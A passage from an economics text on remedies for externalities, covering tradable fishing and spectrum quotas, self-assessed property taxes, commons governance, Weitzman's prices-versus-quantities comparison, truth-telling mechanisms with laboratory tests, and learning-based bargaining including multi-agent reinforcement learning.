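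Kaplow and Shavell (1995), in *Do Liability Rules Facilitate Bargaining?*, replied that the extra information has an uncertain effect on bargaining. They agreed that liability rules are likely to do better, but their reason was that bargaining sometimes fails, and a liability rule then leaves a better result. The concert example supports their explanation, since most of its gain comes without bargaining. Segal and Whinston found that the best damages are often close to the average harm, which is also what a court should choose if nobody could bargain. They also found that a liability rule very close to a plain property right does worse than the property right.

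Property rules do better under other assumptions. *Ask don't just take* (Engert and Hofmann, 2018) models a case where enforcement is costly and only the owner's value is private information. In that model, if the owner has all the bargaining power, only a property rule leads to the best outcome.

Bar-Gill and Engel (2017), in *How to Protect Entitlements*, varied the strength of protection in an experiment with 190 students. One student in each pair earned a token worth 48 by counting digits in tables. The other could take it, but it was then worth only 24 and the taker had to pay damages, which ranged from 0 to 30 across versions. Owners could offer the other student money not to take it. Only 38 per cent of these cases ended in a deal, but the token stayed with its owner in 77 per cent, because most students who were still free to take it chose not to.

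Weaker protection favoured deals. Owners tended to offer more when they stood to lose more. Less predictably, many takers demanded more money when damages were higher, perhaps because a taking seems more acceptable if the owner is compensated. The gap between offers and demands therefore tended to widen as protection increased. The stakes were small and the students could not talk, so the result may not apply to neighbours who know each other.

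### Dividing the space into shares

A court can protect a neighbour's quiet, but nobody owns a particular fish in the sea. A government can still create tradable rights to use part of such a resource. Suppose x tons of fish are worth 12x − x² to a small boat and 20x − x² to a large one, and each ton caught reduces the value of other people's later catches by 6. Without regulation, the small boat catches 6 tons and the large one catches 10.

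1. The government caps the total at 10 tons.
2. It gives each boat the right to 5 tons. One more ton would then be worth 2 to the small boat and 10 to the large one.
3. The boats trade until another ton is worth the same to both. The small boat sells 2 tons of its quota at a price of 6, so it catches 3 tons and the large boat catches 7.

Trading raises the combined value of the catch from 110 to 118. The price equals the harm from each ton because the government chose the right cap. Trading cannot correct a cap that is too high or too low.

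| How the government allocates the quota | Catches after trading | Small boat's payoff | Large boat's payoff | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tons to each | 3 and 7 | 39 | 79 | 0 |
| 10 tons to the small boat | 3 and 7 | 69 | 49 | 0 |
| Auction at 6 a ton | 3 and 7 | 9 | 49 | 60 |

David Montgomery proved in 1972 that the initial allocation of pollution permits does not affect who ends up polluting if the market is competitive and trading is free, though it does affect how wealth is distributed. Two boats are too few to make a competitive market, so the example assumes that they behave as though there were many.

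The first allocation matters when trading is costly. If it costs 4 to transfer each ton of quota, the small boat ends up with 4 tons when it starts with 5 or 10, but with only 2 when it starts with none. Fishers may also catch more than they should today if they expect the government to base future quotas on present catches.

Libecap explains that the first allocation is often the hardest part politically because skilled crews may do well under open access and resist equal quotas. Giving them quota in proportion to past catches can win their support. Share owners also benefit from a healthy stock, because a larger total catch in future makes each share more valuable. Ordinary limits on boats or equipment, by contrast, impose costs on today's fishers but spread the benefits widely.

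By 1990, boats in British Columbia's halibut fishery were racing to catch as much as possible in a six-day season. After the fishery introduced individual quotas in 1991, the season lasted about eight months. Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared more than 11,000 fisheries in 2008 and found that those with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed by 2003. But managers may have chosen healthier fisheries for catch shares. Timothy Essington's 2010 study of fifteen North American programmes found steadier catches and less discarded fish, but no general improvement in fish stocks. In 2017 Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith matched American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that did not, and found that catch shares slowed the race to fish. The evidence that trading reduces waste is therefore stronger than the evidence that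 it restores fish stocks, which depend more on the cap on total catch.

Radio spectrum shows how much harm a poor first allocation can do. In the 1980s the US government gave away many mobile-phone licences by lottery. One went to a group of dentists, who sold the right to serve Cape Cod to a telephone company for about $41 million. Companies that could use the licences eventually acquired them, but took years to assemble large networks by buying from scattered winners. The government began auctioning licences in 1994, thirty-five years after Coase argued for doing so.

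In 2016 and 2017 the US government bought channels back from television stations to resell them to mobile companies. The stations received about $10 billion and the mobile companies paid almost $20 billion. Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim and colleagues found that investors had bought up stations beforehand, and that an owner of several stations could raise the price by keeping some off the market. Montgomery's result requires competition among sellers, which even a well-designed market does not guarantee.

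### Owners who name their own price

An owner who expects to hold a right for years can also refuse to sell it at a reasonable price. The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl propose that owners declare what their property is worth, pay a yearly tax on that amount, and sell to anyone who offers that amount. Arnold Harberger suggested something similar for property taxes in the 1960s. This resembles a liability rule in which the owner sets the damages instead of a court.

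Suppose the neighbour owns the evening and it is worth c to her, while the musician's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she names a price p, the musician buys with probability 1 − p. With a tax rate t, her expected payoff is

p(1 − p) + pc − tp,

which is highest at p = (1 + c − t)/2. Without a tax she asks too much. The tax pulls the price down, and she names her true value if the tax rate equals the chance of a sale.

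| Tax rate | Price if the evening is worth 0.4 to her | Share of possible gain, averaged over all values | What she keeps of an improvement worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 75% | 100 |
| 25% | 0.575 | 89% | 75 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 94% | 50 |

A tax rate of 50 per cent gives a better result than the 84 per cent that the best voluntary bargaining can achieve. This is possible because the owner must take part and pay the tax. An authority could return the revenue as a fixed payment.

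The last column shows that easier transfer weakens the owner's incentive to invest. Suppose she could improve the courtyard for 60, and the improvement would be worth 100 to whoever controlled it next. Her declared price, and so the amount on which she pays tax, would rise by 100. At a tax rate of 50 per cent she would keep only 50, less than the improvement costs, so she would not make it. At 25 per cent she would keep 75 and make it. Posner and Weyl therefore recommend a tax rate below the chance of a sale.

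Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang have proposed a version for radio spectrum and fishing rights, in which the holder must give up or buy back a fixed fraction of the licence every year. Such licences suit companies better than households, because a family that values its home highly would have to pay a high tax to be sure of keeping it.

### Ownership by a group or by one person

People who share a pasture or a fishing ground sometimes govern it without dividing it up. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many such arrangements in a 1990 book and found that the lasting ones generally had these features:

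- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
- Most users can help change the rules.
- The users, or people answerable to them, keep watch.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Disputes are cheap to settle.
- The government lets the users organise.
- Large systems have smaller groups within them.

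The pasture example shows why monitoring matters. Two herders who act separately keep 40 animals each and earn 1,600 each. If they agree on 30 each, both earn 1,800. A herder who secretly keeps 45 while the other keeps 30 earns 2,025. The cheater gains 225 once but loses 200 in every later year if the other herder finds out and the agreement collapses. If nobody counts the animals, the cheater can gain 225 every year.

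In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the official who fined offenders kept half the fine. Such a rule may not produce the best number of cows, but a simple limit that people obey can work better than an ideal one that nobody can check. Libecap adds that agreement is easier when users are similar, talk often and understand the resource. Most of these advantages are missing where thousands of factories share a city's air.

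Someone who owned the whole pasture would keep 60 animals and earn 3,600 without needing an agreement. But separate owners may not be able to reach that outcome by merging. Three separate herders earn 900 each. If two of them merge their herds into one business, there are in effect two herders, and the merged pair earn 1,600 between them, down from 1,800, while the third herder earns 1,600 alone. A merger of all three would bring each of them 1,200, so every herder would rather stay out and let the other two merge. A buyer could solve this by making one offer that takes effect only if all three accept, but then any one of them could block the deal.

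Single ownership can also replace the spillover with monopoly pricing. An owner of a small pasture sells milk at the market price and has no reason to keep fewer than 60 cows. If one person owned every pasture that supplied a town, keeping fewer cows would raise the price that the town's customers pay for milk.

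## What can be done when the true costs are unknown?

The fishing quotas worked because the government had chosen the right total catch, and the tax on the musician worked because the authority knew to charge 6 an hour. An authority that doesn't know the costs can choose the policy that would do the least damage if set at the wrong level, or it can try to get the information from the people who have it.

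### Is a tax or a limit safer?

With full information, a tax of 6 an hour and a limit of three hours have the same effect, and calculating either requires the same knowledge. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, observed that economists nevertheless tended to prefer prices, while most other people preferred direct limits. He compared the two when the regulator makes a mistake.

Suppose the regulator thinks another hour of playing is worth 12 − 2h to the musician, but the true figure is 2 higher or 2 lower, with equal chances. Only the musician knows which. Under a tax of 6, the musician plays four hours if the music is worth more than expected and two if it is worth less. Under a limit of three hours, the musician plays three hours either way. The best amounts are 3½ and 2½ hours, so both policies miss the best amount by half an hour, the tax because it makes the hours vary too much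 and the limit because it keeps them fixed. Each gives an average total of 18, compared with 18.5 under perfect knowledge.

Suppose that another hour does the neighbour h + 3 of harm instead of 2h. At three hours this is still 6, so the regulator chooses the same tax and the same limit. But the harm rises more slowly, so the best amounts are now about 3⅔ and 2⅓ hours, and the tax comes closer to them. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which the neighbour doesn't mind the first hour and a half but finds each further hour much worse.

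| Harm from another hour | Average total with a tax of 6 | Average total with a limit of three hours | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + 3 | 14 | 13.5 | 14.17 |
| 2h | 18 | 18 | 18.5 |
| 0 at first, then 4h − 6 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 22.83 |

Weitzman's formula gives the difference between the first two columns of totals:

advantage of the tax = σ²(b − d) / 2b²

Here b is how fast the marginal benefit falls with each hour, d is how fast the marginal harm rises, and σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of the marginal benefit, which is 4 in the example. The formula has two parts. An error of 2 moves the hours by 2/b under a tax, and because the musician plays more when playing is worth more, this raises the average benefit by σ²/2b. But uneven hours also raise the average harm by dσ²/2b², since a long session adds more harm than a short one saves. **A tax does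 better when the marginal harm is flatter than the marginal benefit, and a limit does better when it is steeper.**

The regulator's errors about the harm do not appear in the formula because the musician doesn't respond to them under either policy, so they cause the same loss under both. This changes if the two errors are correlated. Suppose that during exams an hour of practice is worth 2 more to the musician, who has an audition, and does 1 more harm to the neighbour, who is revising, and that both figures are lower by the same amounts in the rest of the year. If the marginal harm is about 2h, the tax then leads to the longest sessions when quiet matters most, and does worse than the limit by 1 on average.

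A limit is safest when harm jumps at some threshold, such as the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. Weitzman also gives the example of an emergency rescue, where it would be better to order a certain number of flights, even if other airlines could supply them at lower cost, than to name a price and see how many aircraft turn up. A tax is better suited to carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for so long that one year's emissions hardly change the harm done by the next ton.

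A tax can also go badly wrong when the marginal benefit changes little with each extra hour. If it fell by only ½ per hour, a tax set 2 too high or too low would change the musician's hours by four.

The case for a tax is stronger when there are many polluters whose costs vary independently. Some will pollute more than expected and others less, so the errors partly cancel in the total, and a single tax leads the firms that can cut pollution most cheaply to cut it most. Weitzman compared the tax with fixed quotas for each firm, but letting firms trade their quotas would also shift the cuts to those that can make them most cheaply. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can still do better than tradable ones if the firms' emissions are not perfect substitutes, for instance because they harm different places. This can be true even when the exchange rate between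 permits reflects the expected difference in harm.

Weitzman considered only a single price and a single quantity because both are easy to announce and understand. For one musician, a charge equal to the harm, h², does better than either. The musician then plays the best number of hours whichever way the regulator was wrong, and the average total is 18.5. But the regulator must know the harm at every number of hours, and when many sources contribute to one total, the harm from each depends on what the others do.

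### Raising the tax until it works

Often the authority can't estimate the harm at all. Baumol and Oates proposed that it choose a standard, such as a maximum amount of sulphur in the city's air, and raise a uniform tax on emissions until the air meets it. The authority can then set the tax rate by measuring the air, without estimating the harm.

Suppose two factories each emit 11 tons of sulphur and the city wants to halve the total. Cutting x tons costs the first factory x²/2 and the second 5x², so if both have cut the same amount, the next ton costs the second ten times as much. The city tries a tax of 5 a ton. The first factory cuts 5 tons and the second half a ton, which is half of what the city wants. At a tax of 10, they cut 10 tons and 1 ton, which meets the target.

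| Policy | Cut by the first factory | Cut by the second factory | Total cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each halves its emissions | 5.5 | 5.5 | 166 |
| Tax of 10 a ton | 10 | 1 | 55 |

No other way of cutting 11 tons is cheaper. Each factory cuts until another ton would cost it 10, so moving a ton of cuts from one factory to the other would save nothing. The result requires only that firms keep their costs down, so it also holds for a monopolist or a firm that cares more about growth than profit. Baumol and Oates cite a calculation for river water in which a uniform charge would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

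The method also depends on firms treating the tax as fixed. If a large factory knows the city will raise the rate when the air stays dirty, it has a reason to cut emissions more than it otherwise would, to keep the rate down. Each change in the rate also makes firms adjust their equipment again, so Baumol and Oates advise warning them that it may change.

The standard is still a guess. The city in the example has halved its sulphur as cheaply as possible, but it may have been better to cut a third or three quarters. If the standard turns out to be cheap to meet, the city can tighten it. Baumol and Oates would use the method only where the harm is clearly large and fairly cheap to reduce, because almost any reasonable standard is then better than doing nothing. They call it "perverse perfectionism" to reject such standards because they are unlikely to be exactly right.

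### Paying people to tell the truth

An authority could ask people what they would gain and lose, but they would exaggerate. Between 1961 and 1973, the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out how to set payments so that each person does best by answering honestly. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

Suppose a flat wants to hold a party worth 30 to it, and two other flats would lose 10 and 12. The landlord asks all three for their figures and allows the party if the total is positive. The total is 30 − 10 − 12 = 8, so the party goes ahead. Each flat then pays

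the others' total if this flat were absent − the others' total as things are.

Without the host there would be no party, and the other two flats would have a combined payoff of 0. With the host they have −22, so the host pays 22. The party would still go ahead if either of the other flats were left out, so neither changes the decision and neither pays. Sandholm's charge on residents of crowded blocks follows the same formula, but the authority in that case already knew how crowding affected people, while here it relies on what they report.

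| Flat | Payoff if honest | Payoff from a lie that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Host, gains 30 | 30 − 22 = 8 | 0, by claiming less than 22 |
| Neighbour who loses 10 | −10 | −18, by claiming to lose more than 18 |
| Neighbour who loses 12 | −12 | −20, by claiming to lose more than 20 |

A neighbour who stops the party by exaggerating the harm has to pay for what the others lose. A lie that doesn't change the decision doesn't change the liar's payment either, so neighbours gain nothing by lying.

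The argument works for any number of people and choices:

1. The authority chooses the option with the largest reported total.
2. After the payment, each person's payoff is their true value for that option, plus the others' reported total for it, minus the others' total in this person's absence.
3. Nobody can affect the last of these terms by what they report.
4. The first two terms add up to exactly the total that the authority maximises if this person is honest. An honest report therefore leads the authority to choose the option that is best for the person reporting, even if everyone else is lying.

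When several people want the same thing, such as the courtyard for an evening, the mechanism becomes an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. When the choice is how many hours the musician may play, the musician reports the benefit of each possible number of hours, the neighbour reports the harm, and the authority allows three hours. The musician pays 9 for the harm to the neighbour. The neighbour also pays 9, because the neighbour's presence reduces the musician's benefit from 36 to 27.

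### Where does the money go?

Paying the host's 22 to the two flats that suffer would encourage them to exaggerate their losses. If the landlord repaid each flat the loss it claimed, the neighbour who loses 10 could claim 17 and receive it. The party would still go ahead, since 17 + 12 is less than 30. Sharing the money equally doesn't solve this, because a bigger claim still raises the host's payment and so both shares.

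If the money leaves the building, the party makes the three flats worse off as a group. The host gains 8 and the others lose 22, a combined loss of 14. Including the landlord's 22, the party creates a total gain of 8. In the music example, the authority receives the whole gain of 18.

Two buildings can exchange the money they collect, since nobody can affect the other building's total. The landlord can also return some of the money within the building, as long as each flat's refund depends only on the other flats' reports. For example, each flat could receive a third of what the mechanism would have collected without it. The host would get nothing, the neighbour who loses 10 would get 4 and the one who loses 12 would get 3.33. The other 14.67 would still have to leave the building. In some cases, refunds of this kind add up to more than the landlord collects.

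The losing flats also have to accept the party without being paid. If they had the right to refuse it, one would have to be paid 18 and the other 20 for them to report their costs honestly and agree to the party, while the host would still pay only 22. An outsider would have to supply the missing 16, as expected from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

People can gain by lying together, though not alone. If both neighbours claim to lose 31, the landlord forbids the party, and neither pays because the other's claim would have been enough to stop it. Together they save 22, and the host loses 8. The host can also cheat with the help of a fourth flat that doesn't care about the party. If each of them claims to gain 23, the party goes ahead and neither pays, even if it is worth only 5 to the host. The mechanism also assumes quasilinear payoffs, so a host who can't afford 22 has a reason to report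 less than the party is worth.

### When the neighbours know and the authority doesn't

Two neighbours may know each other's costs well when no outsider does. In *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (1994), the economist Hal Varian showed how an authority can use what they know. He called his procedure the compensation mechanism. For the musician and the neighbour it works as follows:

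1. At the same time, the musician announces a price p and the neighbour announces a price q.
2. The musician sees both prices and chooses how long to play.
3. The musician pays q for each hour, plus a penalty of (p − q)². The neighbour receives p for each hour.

Each person therefore sets the price that the other will face. Working backwards shows what they will announce. The musician plays until 12 − 2h = q, which gives 6 − q/2 hours. The musician's own announcement affects only the penalty, so the musician tries to match q.

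The neighbour receives ph for h hours of music and suffers h² of harm, so the neighbour would like p/2 hours. The neighbour can make the musician play that long by announcing q = 12 − p. The two prices match only if both are 6. The musician then plays three hours and pays 18, which goes to the neighbour, and each ends with 9.

If the musician expected the neighbour to announce 8, for example, the musician would announce 8 too. But a neighbour who receives 8 an hour wants four hours of music, and would announce 4 to encourage the musician to play longer. The neighbour can't gain by exaggerating the harm, because that raises only what the musician pays, which reduces the number of paid hours.

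Two people who know this much could also bargain, but they might quarrel over how to divide the 18. The mechanism settles the division in advance. It also works for groups of three or more, where the authority can always balance the payments by sharing any surplus or shortfall among those who didn't cause it.

When only two people are involved, they can take money from the authority by agreeing to announce different prices. Suppose the musician announces 7 and the neighbour 5. The musician plays 3½ hours. The authority pays out 24.5, collects 17.5 and receives a penalty of 4, so it loses 3. The pair end with 20.5 between them instead of 18. A larger penalty makes this less profitable.

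The prediction that both announce 6 also depends on the musician always playing the hours that pay best once the prices are fixed. If the musician plays the same hours whatever the neighbour announces, any pair of matching prices can be an equilibrium.

### Tests in the laboratory

Students have found the mechanism harder than the theory suggests. In *Does the Varian Mechanism Work?*, Hamaguchi, Mitani and Saijo (2003) tested it with a trade in which one player could take over part of the other's duty to reduce emissions, but they did not tell the players that the game was about the environment. Twenty fixed pairs played twenty rounds each. Half the pairs faced a small penalty for announcing different prices, and half faced a large one. The predicted prices and quantity appeared in none of the 200 results with the small penalty and 5 of the 200 with the large one.

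Many pairs instead found a way to take the organisers' money, although they couldn't talk to each other. The first player took over all ten units of the second player's duty and received 15 for each, while the second player paid nothing. This happened 60 times with the small penalty and 31 times with the large one. Reducing emissions this way cost 150 instead of the lowest possible 105, but with the small penalty the pair paid only 10 of it. One pair in each group also settled on matching prices of 8 instead of the predicted 9 and kept them for most or all of the game.

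Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, made such cooperation harder by giving each of their 324 students a new, randomly chosen partner every round. They also tried adding a penalty for the second player, who corresponds to the neighbour. In each of sixty rounds, players chose a whole-number price from 0 to 40, and the theory predicted 16. The table shows the prices players announced in the last twenty rounds.

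| | Varian's original rules | With a penalty for both players |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the predicted price | 4–6% | 13–32% |
| Within 1 of the predicted price | 20–30% | 37–65% |

The musician's case shows why the second penalty may help. Suppose both start by announcing 8, and each then gives the best reply to the other's last price. The musician's and neighbour's prices cycle through (8, 8), (8, 4), (4, 4) and (4, 8), then repeat without ever reaching 6. If each moves only halfway towards the best reply, the prices settle at 6. Adding a penalty of ¼(p − q)² for the neighbour prevents the cycle, because 6 is then the neighbour's best announcement whatever the musician announces.

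In Chen and Gazzale's game, the penalty that had this effect was 20 times the squared difference. A penalty of 18 worked about as well, and 40 worked no better. Many players also deviated slightly from the prediction because small mistakes cost them almost nothing. With penalties of 20 for both players, announcing a price 1 away from the prediction cost the first player half a cent and the second 1.4 cents.

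The mechanism has done better in simpler games. Chen and Gazzale report that when James Andreoni and Varian let players offer to pay each other for cooperating in a prisoners' dilemma, the cooperation rate nearly doubled to two thirds. In *Choice overload, coordination and inequality*, Midler, Figuières and Willinger (2013) compared earlier tests and suspected that too many choices, too many equilibria or unequal payoffs explained the mechanism's failures. They tested each explanation with 232 students. One player in each pair could choose either 14 for themselves and 6 for the other player, or 8 for themselves and 32 for the other. The other player could offer compensation for the second choice.

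Adding more possible prices made the mechanism less effective, but adding more equilibria did not. Unequal payoffs also affected its performance, though not always in the same way, because a very unequal outcome sometimes made a fairer one more attractive. This suggests that an authority using the mechanism should offer a short list of prices, including one that divides the gains evenly.

### Players who learn by trial

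Sometimes people don't know even their own costs. A factory may find out how much a cleaner process costs only by using it. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, studied whether Coasean bargaining still works in such cases. In their model, one player's action affects both players, and neither knows the average payoff from any action. They choose repeatedly and see a payoff that varies by chance each time.

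Each player tries to keep regret low, where regret is the total shortfall compared with always having made the best choice. Without payments, a musician who learns well will discover that playing six hours is best for the musician and keep doing so. The better the musician learns, the more consistently the pair lose 18 a day, whatever the neighbour learns.

Now let the neighbour offer a payment each day for a particular number of hours. The lowest payment that persuades the musician to play three hours is 36 − 27 = 9, but neither knows this at first. The neighbour can find it as follows:

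1. Offer 16 for three hours, and keep the offer the same for many days. The musician gradually learns that accepting is better.
2. Offer 8 for many days. The musician learns to refuse.
3. Try 12 and then 10, which the musician accepts, and continue halving the gap until the offer is close to 9.
4. Do the same for every other number of hours.
5. Learn which number of hours is best after subtracting its price, and offer that price plus a little extra.

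Scheid and colleagues prove that the average loss then shrinks towards zero, so the pair end up close to the best total. With a standard learning method, their guaranteed limit on the average loss falls roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. In their simulation of two firms, which ran for five million rounds, the first firm's own best output was 5, but it moved to 8, the best output for both together, once the other firm could pay it. They also show that the method works if the other player holds the right.

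The proof assumes that the musician learns from each offer and accepts whenever doing so is worthwhile. A musician who thought ahead would refuse offers of 10 and even 16 to teach the neighbour to offer more. If the musician learns sincerely, the neighbour gets the whole gain of 18 and the musician ends with the same 36 as before, so the musician has a strong reason to bluff. The result therefore solves the problem of people not knowing their own costs, but not the problem of people hiding them from the other side.

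Researchers have tried similar remedies on artificial agents that learn by reinforcement, repeating a task many times and shifting towards the actions that brought more reward. In one widely used test, agents move around a grid and pick apples, which grow only while somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so agents that learn separately tend to leave it to others until the apples run out. In 2020 Jiachen Yang and colleagues let agents learn to reward one another, and some then cleaned while others picked.

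In 2022 Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let agents make binding contracts to transfer reward under stated conditions. They proved that if every agent can see everything in the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium without empty threats produces the largest possible total reward. They tested contracts in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. Stephan Zheng and colleagues had earlier built a grid world in which a planner learned to set taxes while agents learned to work and trade, but the planner taxed income, not spillovers.

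Someone who designs all the agents can write a tax or a contract directly into their rewards, so no separate enforcement is needed. The designer can also estimate the harm an agent causes by running the simulation again without it, whereas a city can't replay its traffic without a particular driver. Neither advantage is available when the agents belong to different owners.
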